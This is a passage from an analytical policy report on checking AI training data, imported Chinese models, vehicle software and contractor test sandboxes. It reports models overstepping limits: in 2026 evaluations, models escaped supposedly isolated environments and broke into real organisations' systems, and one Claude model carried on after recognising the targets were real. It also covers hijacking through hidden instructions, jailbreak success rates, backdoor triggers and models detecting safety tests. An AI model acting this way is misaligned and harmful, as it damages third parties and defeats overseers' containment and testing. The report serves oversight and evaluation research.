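In practice, the burden of persuasion fell on outside researchers, who had to show that the dataset contained illegal images before anyone withdrew it. They had not made the dataset and could not lawfully look at the images. Thiel said that people in the field had shared anecdotes about the problem for some time, but nobody had measured it, partly because the law barred them from searching for such images.

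The legal obstacle does not excuse a publisher from checking. C3P can view and verify the images in Canada, and the IWF can do so in Britain under an agreement with prosecutors. A publisher can therefore give such a body its hashes or links and receive a list of matches. Thiel thought LAION could have removed every known image by consulting a child-safety organisation while building the dataset. LAION's own matching later succeeded, which supports his view, at least for images with exact copies on the lists. So it would be reasonable to make the publisher responsible for arranging the check and an authorised body responsible for confirming the results.

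LAION was also easier to investigate than its competitors because its dataset was public. Thiel suspected that other generative models had the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders could not examine their data. If only open datasets face this kind of scrutiny, publishers have a reason to keep theirs closed.

### British law on authorised testing

Hash matching can find known abuse images in a dataset, but it cannot show whether a trained model can generate new ones. A developer who tested this directly might commit a crime if the model produced such an image. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said that British law blocked companies from such tests or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. A regulator that required proof of safety would have been asking for evidence that developers could not gather without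 legal risk.

The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, provides a way round this by allowing ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The act also makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an AI model made to generate such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says this offence is aimed at people who optimise models for this purpose, not at AI developers in general.

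The act did not immediately permit testing. According to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), only certain provisions came into force on 29 June 2026, and the testing defence depends on further regulations. The defence concerns what a technology can create, so it would not by itself authorise a company to open suspicious files in a training set.

### What later searches found

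AI companies now search their own data for known abuse images, and the results show that even a large number of reports can establish little. In January 2026, a Bloomberg investigation published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) revealed that Amazon had reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items from its training data in 2025. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports that year, up from 67,000 in 2024, and most came from Amazon.

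Amazon said it removed the items before training and had set its scanner to an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced a high percentage of false positives. A low threshold makes sense for deciding what to delete, since a company loses little by discarding a harmless picture, but it works badly for reports to investigators, who must sort out the false alarms. Amazon had obtained the data from outside sources and could not say where the items came from, so NCMEC called the reports "inactionable". Better provenance records would have helped even though Amazon had already checked the contents.

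Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains that Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. Journalists and lawmakers thought the reports were about AI-generated images, but none of Amazon's were. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for several reasons. Google and OpenAI also told Bloomberg that they had found and reported suspected material in training data, while Anthropic said it had reported none in its own.

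Smaller datasets can have the same problem. In late 2025 C3P announced that it had found more than 120 images of known victims in NudeNet, a set of over 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity. The dataset had been available to researchers since June 2019. According to *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, C3P reviewed 50 of the more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. Researchers in the second group may never have seen the dataset, so they had less chance to notice what was in it.

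### Would disclosure have helped?

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. It applies to systems made available since January 2022 and requires the summary to cover 12 kinds of information (Goodwin, 2026). These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, whether the data contain personal information, and whether the developer cleaned the data and why. The number of illegal items the developer found is not among the 12.

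In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template for the training-content summary that the EU's AI Act requires for general-purpose models. Developers must name the main datasets, describe licensed, scraped, user and synthetic data, and list the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume of content, though small companies can give a shorter list. They must also describe in general terms what they did to remove illegal content. This goes somewhat further than California's law, but the template does not require developers to publish the results of a scan.

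Companies' compliance is hard to measure. Under AB 2013, each developer posts its disclosure on its own website, so there is no single register to count. In the EU, a missing summary is not yet a breach if the model predates August 2025.

On 29 December 2025, xAI sued to overturn AB 2013. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, PPC Land (2026) reported. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. The law stayed in force because xAI had the burden of persuasion, but the judge did not make a final decision on whether it is constitutional.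 The case has been appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to the privacy association IAPP.

Full compliance with either law would probably not have exposed the problem in LAION-5B. A developer could have truthfully named the dataset, given its size and said that LAION had filtered it. A list of domains would not have raised much suspicion either, since the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that some of the images came from mainstream social media sites. LAION had already disclosed every link, which is far more than these laws require, and more than a year still passed before anyone measured the problem.

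Like a published hash, disclosure helps to trace affected models once somebody has found a problem. To provide evidence about a dataset's contents, a developer would have to report which hash lists it scanned the data against, the date of those lists, how many matches it found and what it did with them. This would reveal less about xAI's methods than a list of its sources would. The scan would cover only illegal images known on that date, so the developer would have to repeat it as the lists grew.

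## Imported models and vehicle software in the United States

Outside researchers had to find the illegal images in LAION-5B because its publisher had not looked hard enough. The US government has done much of the checking of Chinese AI models itself, and it has banned one developer's products from its civilian agencies. For software in cars, it instead requires the manufacturer to declare that the software did not come from China or Russia and to keep evidence supporting the declaration.

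### What the government's testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published tests of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap open-weight models had become popular that year. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

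Three of the results concern security or political content:

- **Hijacking.** An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on the leading US models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.
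- **Jailbreaking.** A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.
- **Political content.** The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. i-HLS, a security-news site, says the test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics.

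These results matter to different buyers. If the hospital's note-writing assistant searched the web for drug names, an attacker could use a website to try to hijack it, so the first result would be a good reason to pick another model. Jailbreaks are less of a concern for the hospital because its doctors are not trying to get malicious answers, and a bad answer about Tiananmen Square would pose almost no risk to it.

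Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the researchers called the findings preliminary and limited to the areas they tested. "Twelve times more likely" also means little without the underlying rates, since it could describe 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The political test covered only one government's narratives.

The larger problem was how officials interpreted the results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", although CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* drew attention to the phrase "adversary AI". Because the department that published the tests also promotes American AI, there is reason to want someone else to repeat them, even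 if the department's role doesn't suggest the numbers are wrong.

### Later Chinese models

CAISI has since published evaluations of several more Chinese models.

| Published | Model and developer | Main result for a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the best US models; no security results |
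| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | No public hijacking attack worked; weaker safeguards on biology than US models |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | Tests of cyberattack skills only |

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking far better than the 2025 results suggested it would. In the test described in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to try to get each model to perform four different harmful tasks. For every combination, they chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of these attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2. The evaluators then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more of these than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models.

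Its other safeguards were uneven. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models. Z.ai had published no security results of its own, so buyers had only CAISI's to rely on.

CAISI tested the closed US models with their developers' usual filters, but tested GLM-5.2 without any additional filters. This comparison is fair for a buyer who wants to know what each product does as supplied. But it does not show that the American models themselves are better trained, and a firm that downloads GLM-5.2 could add its own filters. CAISI also ran the downloaded file on its own servers, so the results may not apply to the online service Z.ai sells.

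The evaluation of V4 Pro shows the value of an independent tester. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), which committed to a list of tests in advance and included some unpublished ones, found it comparable to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. It also found V4 Pro cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas the 2025 report had found DeepSeek's models more expensive. A government finding about one version can therefore be out of date within months.

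UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3 for a different danger, its ability to attack other people's computers. On a simulated company network, the model completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This result matters to anyone a user of Kimi K3 might attack, but it is little evidence of whether the model puts a company that installs it at risk.

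The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has asked the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major release, according to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese account of the think tank's report. The Kimi K3 assessment took seven days and was explicitly preliminary. Three days should be enough to try a list of known hijacking attacks, but probably not to do much else.

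### Weaknesses, backdoors and Chinese law

Public debate about Chinese models often treats three separate risks as one.

| Risk | Example | Public evidence | Does running a downloaded copy help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured weakness | The model obeys instructions hidden in an email | Strong for DeepSeek's 2025 models; much weaker for GLM-5.2 | No |
| Hidden backdoor | The model writes sabotaged code when it sees a secret phrase | Officials say it is possible; CAISI's results report none | No |
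| Legal risk from the home state | Chinese authorities obtain what users typed | DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the state wide access | Yes, largely |

There is good evidence of legal risk for DeepSeek's app and online service. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the app sends data to China. This evidence does not apply to a company that runs the open-weight model on its own computers, because the company does not send its prompts to DeepSeek. Chinese authorities might still order a developer to put a backdoor in a model before release, but nobody could establish that by reading a privacy policy.

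The evidence of backdoors is thin. When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) acted against DeepSeek in 2026, it said the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the research DHS cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. A badly written app is a real problem for people who install it, but it is not evidence about the model. (Congressional investigators have added a classified annex to a later report, so the government may know more than it has published.)

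A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose within months from almost none to nearly the level of American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is a reason for caution about CAISI's favourable findings on GLM-5.2, and equally about favourable findings on American models.

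### Insecure code for Tibet

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. This independent finding falls somewhere between a measured weakness and a backdoor.

CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of wording and gave each of the 6,050 resulting prompts to DeepSeek's R1 model five times. It used the downloadable model, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not have affected the results. Without any added political wording, 19% of R1's programs had serious vulnerabilities. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%, although the added words had nothing to do with the programming. R1 also refused about 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned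 in China, sometimes after writing a plan for a full answer in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike's headline claim of a rise of "up to 50%" is relative, which makes the increase easy to exaggerate. For the Tibetan control system, the rise was 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the original 19% rate. Most of the programs had no serious vulnerability even with the sensitive wording. The original rate is probably the greater concern for a buyer, because it affects everybody.

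CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had planted the behaviour deliberately. It suggested that training a model to follow the party line could have taught it to associate certain words with something bad, and that this association then affected unrelated work. The company's earlier tests, which the *Washington Post* reported in September 2025, fit this explanation better than a plot against Beijing's critics. In those tests, flaws in code for industrial control systems rose from 22.8% to 42.1% when testers told the model that the Islamic State would run the systems. Training could lead a model to give disfavoured groups poorer help without anybody intending sabotage. CrowdStrike's results also cannot rule out that the training data contained worse code from some regions.

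Whether the flaw is deliberate may not matter much to the buyer, since a Tibetan charity that used R1 to build its website would get more vulnerable code either way. But it matters when deciding whether to distrust other models from the same country. A side effect of censorship would be likely in any model with similar training, whereas a deliberate backdoor would depend on what one developer did.

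CrowdStrike found the effect because it could guess the relevant words from Beijing's publicly known sensitivities. Someone hiding a backdoor would not choose a trigger as easy to guess as "Tibet". The study is therefore good evidence that testers can find politically linked faults, but it provides no evidence that they could find a trigger somebody wanted to keep secret.

### The order against DeepSeek

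American restrictions on DeepSeek began long before most of this testing. According to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*, a Pentagon agency began blocking it on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and states including Texas and Virginia also barred it from government devices.

DHS extended the ban to all federal civilian agencies with an order dated 24 July 2026, which became public in October. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June as the date of the Secretary's letter.) Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, along with any "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems, which have separate rules. It also does not stop private businesses or individuals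 from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which a council of agencies recommends that the government exclude a supplier. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* describes the first order under the act, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2025 against the software company Acronis. A company can respond to a recommendation before an order is issued and challenge the order in a federal appeals court afterwards. The government therefore has to give reasons, but it does not have to prove that a product has done harm, and a company that goes to court has to show that the decision was unlawful.

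After that, an agency can keep a product only if the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) grants an exception. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) lists what the application must include: the product's name, the exception requested, the reason (such as the effect on a critical function) and any other steps the agency plans to take to reduce the risk. Applications were due within 60 days of the order. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register.

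The reasons DHS gave fit some uses of DeepSeek much better than others. Its main concern was that prompts would reach China. That applies to the app but not to a downloaded model that an agency runs on its own servers, which the ban on products built with DeepSeek would also appear to cover. The only remaining reason to ban such a copy is that it may contain something harmful, which is true of any model with an undisclosed history. CyberScoop also notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models.

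The order names DeepSeek but not Moonshot AI or Alibaba, whose models come from the same country under the same laws. A consistent presumption by origin would cover all three, so the order is not purely about nationality either.

Suppose the small firm wants to sell its assistant to a federal veterans' hospital. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that contractors with the relevant clause in their contracts must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they have supplied or used any DeepSeek products, including through subcontractors. They must report what they find within three business days. The standard clause defines a reasonable inquiry as a search for information the contractor already has, and does not require an audit. The firm does not know who trained its model, which could be a renamed copy of DeepSeek's.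 Because the firm has no record of this, it could make the inquiry and truthfully report nothing. A competitor that knew from its own good records that it was using DeepSeek would lose the contract.

Wider restrictions have stalled so far. A bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices dates from February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). In June 2026, an interagency panel was reported to have approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign companies, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). A month later, officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning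 them, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to the DHS order as an "overstretching" of national security, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*.

### Should origin decide the matter?

The best argument for presuming that a Chinese model is unsafe is that tests can't rule out hidden behaviour. If testing can't settle the question, a buyer has to consider who had the opportunity and motive to tamper. A government with legal power over the developer and an interest in spying on the buyer has both. Two House committees take roughly this position in a joint report of November 2026, finding that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

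In the foreword, House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recalls that Congress warned about Huawei's network equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later required a $5 billion programme. The committees expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can download, adapt and rename a model, then put it in another product. If they are right, waiting for proof could be expensive even if the proof eventually arrives.

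However, the same ease of copying makes a rule about origin hard to apply. Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face in *Two Loops*. It is unclear whether a model is still Chinese after a Californian company has spent a year retraining it. A ban on named suppliers also treats an anonymous model better than a documented Chinese one, although the buyer knows less about the anonymous one.

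A model's country of origin is also a weak sign of whether somebody has tampered with it. The attack that needs only 250 documents works on any developer that trains on the public web, including American developers. GLM-5.2's results suggest that even measured weaknesses vary a good deal between Chinese developers.

A weak sign can still justify a refusal if the stakes are high enough. Suppose that one Chinese model in 200 has a deliberate backdoor, compared with one American model in 1,000. (These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.) Let *B* be the benefit of using a model, *H* the harm if it has a backdoor, and *p* the probability that it has one. A buyer with no better alternative should refuse if

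*p* × *H* > *B*.

The buyer should then refuse the Chinese model if the harm would be more than 200 times the benefit, and the American one if it would be more than 1,000 times. Origin changes the decision only when the ratio is between those two figures. For a system that controls nuclear weapons, the ratio is presumably above both, so its operator shouldn't trust an uninspected model from anywhere. For a tool that suggests titles for internal memos, it is below both. For uses in between, the presumption is reasonable, although safeguards that reduce *H* would do more good because they also protect the buyer against tampering with American models.

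Another argument for the government's side is that a state could use the same backdoor in thousands of organisations at once, so the total harm could be much greater than any one buyer would take into account. For government systems or power grids, this supports a rule more than leaving each company to decide. But the rule should also give suppliers some way to reduce suspicion, such as letting inspectors see their training records. The DHS order provides for a yearly review but, as far as the published terms show, no test that DeepSeek could pass.

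### Declarations for connected cars

The Commerce Department made car manufacturers responsible for finding out where their software came from. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, in January 2025. Connected cars have cameras, microphones and a permanent internet connection, so the bureau feared that China or Russia could use the cars to collect data or interfere with driving.

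The rule covers two kinds of system in passenger vehicles of up to about 10,000 pounds. One is the connectivity system, which handles radio communication above 450 megahertz, such as mobile and Wi-Fi links. The other is automated-driving software that can do all the driving for a sustained period, at least in some conditions. The rule does not cover ordinary cruise control or lane-keeping.

Manufacturers may not knowingly import or sell cars that contain such software if a company that designed, developed, made or supplied it is owned by, controlled by or under the jurisdiction of China or Russia. Companies under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars with these systems in the United States, wherever the software was written. Polestar, a Swedish brand with Chinese owners, told the department in 2024 that the proposal would in effect ban it from selling cars in the country,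 including those it built in South Carolina.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 17 March 2025 | The rule takes effect |
| 17 March 2026 | Software made before this date stays exempt, provided no Chinese or Russian company maintains or alters it afterwards |
| Model year 2027 | The ban on software, and on sales by companies under Chinese or Russian control |
| Model year 2030 | The ban on connectivity hardware (1 January 2029 for parts without a model year) |

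Carmakers can start selling cars of a given model year in January of the previous calendar year, so the software ban began to affect new cars during 2026. Manufacturers of those cars have already had to file declarations.

A manufacturer files a declaration of conformity for each model year, at least 60 days before the first sale or import. In it, the manufacturer identifies itself and the vehicles, and certifies that it has not knowingly broken the ban and that it carried out due diligence. It must also have taken all possible measures, through contracts or otherwise, to ensure that the bureau can get its suppliers' documents on request. It keeps the records for ten years.

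The bureau originally proposed that every declaration include a bill of materials for the car's software and hardware. After manufacturers objected, it let them choose how to carry out due diligence. A company can use inventories, suppliers' statements, outside assessors or some combination. This is cheaper, and probably sensible given how many layers of suppliers a car has, but the bureau receives only the company's conclusion unless it asks for the evidence.

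Suppose a carmaker buys an automated-driving system from a German supplier, whose subsidiary in Shanghai wrote the part that recognises pedestrians. The subsidiary is under Chinese jurisdiction, so the carmaker cannot use the system in a 2027 model unless the exemption for older software applies or the bureau grants a specific authorisation. If the supplier refuses to say who wrote the code, the carmaker cannot honestly certify the system and has to find another supplier. The vehicle rules therefore exclude software of unknown origin by default, while the contractor rules for DeepSeek are weak on this point.

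The carmaker cannot count on avoiding this by asking no questions, because "knowingly" under the rule includes being aware that something is highly probable, and the bureau can infer knowledge from deliberate avoidance of the facts. An importer under the EU's AI Act has more to gain from not reading the documents.

The exemptions leave some unverified software in place. Old Chinese driving code can remain in new cars if someone other than its original developer maintains it, so the rule would allow code with a backdoor written in 2025 if its author did no further work on it. The bureau was evidently more concerned about future updates and continuing access than about what the existing code contained. The rule also exempts open-source software that anyone can inspect and modify, unless a company has changed it for its own product without sharing the changes. It is unclear how this exemption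 applies to an open-weight model with secret training data.

A truthful declaration shows where software came from, not whether it is safe. The German supplier could move the pedestrian work to Munich, train the new system on poisoned images and still satisfy the rule. Safety regulators and the carmaker's engineers would have to find that fault. The rule's advantage is that manufacturers can usually provide what it requires. A carmaker can trace who wrote its software if it pays for the work and puts the right terms in its contracts, but it could not prove that the software contains no hidden trigger.

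## Contractors' test environments and the breaches of 2026

In 2026 several leading AI developers relied on a test environment that they wrongly believed was sealed off from the internet, and their models broke into the systems of real organisations. The unverified input in these cases was the claim of isolation. A simple test could have disproved it, because an open internet connection, unlike a hidden trigger, is easy to detect.

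Before releasing a model, developers want to know how well it could attack computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a piece of information in a simulated network and tells the model to break in and find it. Testers usually switch off some of the model's safeguards to measure its full ability, so they depend on the test environment, or sandbox, to contain the model. *An Isolated Network for Research* (Bishop and Heberlein, 1996) already called an isolated network critical for analysing attack tools, and noted that isolation conflicts with the need to bring in data from the internet.

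Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States, supplies such environments to several competing developers.

### How the breaches came to light

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face. This led Anthropic to review its own tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July, found worrying transcripts that day and had identified three incidents by the next. In six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incidents dated from April.

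Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The other developers learned of their breaches from Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reports hearing from Irregular on 29 July that its models had also reached the internet and entered a real website. OpenAI apparently learned of this breach because Anthropic had reacted to OpenAI's disclosure of the earlier one.

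Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. A spokesperson told CNN that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had inadvertently given a Meta model internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems.

According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular.

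| Developer | How it learned | Time from test to discovery | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review | About three months for the earliest incidents | Anthropic's statement, 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | Unclear | OpenAI's statement, 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular told it in late July | Unclear | A news report, which Meta confirmed on 5 August |
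| Google | Irregular told it in late July | About two months, unless Google noticed earlier | A news report, which Google confirmed on 18 September |

ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Irregular's statement that it told all affected developers in late July, which is the source of the date for Meta and Google.

### Who said the environment was sealed

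OpenAI says its tests were run by Irregular, and news reports say the same of Google's. It is less clear who ran Anthropic's. Anthropic calls the tests its own evaluations and wrote the prompt, while Irregular supplied the environment and chose the name of at least one fictional target. Anthropic says that partners "create and assist in running" some of its evaluations, but it does not say who started these runs.

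The clearest statement that a test environment was isolated was in Anthropic's prompt, which told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic attributes the error to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says neither company knew the connection was open. Its account mentions no written assurance from Irregular and no check of the connection before the runs. OpenAI's models received the same false information. In their reported statements, Meta and Google blame the configuration but do not describe anyone checking it either.

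The false statement probably made the breaches worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on, Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility and wrongly rejected it, and an unreleased research model stopped its attack. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

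Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases. According to ETV Bharat, it also said that it did not need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. This is a weak reason for silence, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems, and its stopping does not show that the next model in the same environment would do so. As Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck said in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, "a model's own judgement is not a containment control".

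### Irregular's account

Irregular published its findings in mid-August in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It said internet access was "unintentionally made available", and focused on a test whose fictional target shared its name with a real website. Its engineers normally check invented names against existing companies and sites, but they missed this obscure one. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. It said the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run.

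Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, was more direct about the cause in November, telling Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The fault had gone unnoticed for months.

In August, Irregular traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", which does not fit well with its customers' accounts. Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Only one of the three involved the shared name. A better name check might have prevented that incident, but the other two would still have happened as long as the connection was open.

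Irregular also said it had waited to publish until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, but Google did not do so for another month, and the same post later refers to "some of the relevant parties". About a week before the post, Irregular had declined to say whether any other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had already noted that Google was on Irregular's list of customers. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the August post did not give the total number of incidents. Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, but readers of the post could not tell that a fourth developer was involved.

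### What evidence would have been reasonable

Before each set of runs, the following would have been reasonable:

- A written specification, agreed by both companies, of what each machine may connect to.
- An attempt to reach an outside address from every machine the model can use. The attempt should fail, and the same attempt from a machine left open on purpose should succeed, because otherwise a broken test would look like a sealed network.
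- A log of outbound connections, with an alarm that stops the run.
- A search of domain registrations for every invented name, repeated before each use in case somebody has since registered it.

The specification would have resolved the misunderstanding, but only the connection test shows whether the machines match the specification. The test also takes very little computer time. If it takes ten seconds, adding it to 5,000 runs would use about 14 hours, spread over many machines. Testers would have to repeat it whenever the set-up changes, and Irregular often varies the parameters between experiments.

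Reading transcripts afterwards is a much less efficient way to find an open connection than testing for one. Anthropic has said that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts. With 6 bad runs in 141,006, a random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. Anthropic would have had to review about 39% of the runs for a 95% chance of including one, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem. A connection test finds an open path whether or not a model ever uses it.

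If a test environment should have no internet connection, any traffic to an outside address is a fault, and the monitor doesn't have to decide whether it looks malicious. SC Media quotes Hogue-Spears recommending this kind of arrangement, in which the network blocks outgoing connections by default and records every attempt. Irregular objects that monitoring is difficult because the logs of a cyber test are naturally full of suspicious activity. That is true of judging what a model does inside the simulated network, but not of detecting traffic that leaves it.

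The objection is stronger for tests that need the internet. Irregular argues that some threats can't be tested realistically without it, since real attackers use it. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a test that began on 25 July, and they acted outside the permitted network. According to OpenAI, security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. Detection therefore took three days in this test, compared with months in an environment that people believed was closed. The comparison is a little unfair to Irregular, because OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July had already put testers on their guard. But it suggests that people monitor a test environment less carefully when they think it has no internet connection.

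Even a successful connection test would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. Proving that a sandbox has no such flaw is as hard as proving that a model has no backdoor. It would be unreasonable to require that proof before every run, but it is far more reasonable to require a check for whether someone has left the connection open.

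### Who could have produced it

Irregular could have produced the evidence most easily, because it controlled the network, knew which machines were in it, and could have used one procedure for all its customers. Four developers had hired an outside tester and ended up with the same fault. But Irregular had reasons not to spend time on further checks, since its customers wanted results in two or three days and the organisations at risk were not its customers.

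The developers were in a better position to insist on the evidence. They supplied models with reduced safeguards, knew roughly what the models could do, and could have withheld them until Irregular showed that the environment was sealed. Anthropic could also have tested the connection itself. It acknowledges that both companies could have done more, and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude for a developer, but if two companies share responsibility for a check, each may assume that the other has done it. Casar (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to Anthropic on 2 September, asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs.

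The contractor should have to produce the evidence and persuade the developer with it, and the developer should refuse by default. If the contractor cannot show a recent connection test, the developer does not start the run. This would usually delay the run by some hours. In 2026 the default was to start the run, and the organisations that bore the risk did not know it existed.

Irregular notes that the site in its main example lacked several common security practices. Better security might have protected the site, but this has little bearing on who should have checked the sandbox, because the site's owner had no way to produce evidence about it. Website owners have to expect criminals, but they can't be expected to anticipate a test that two companies have assured themselves is harmless.

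### What the companies changed

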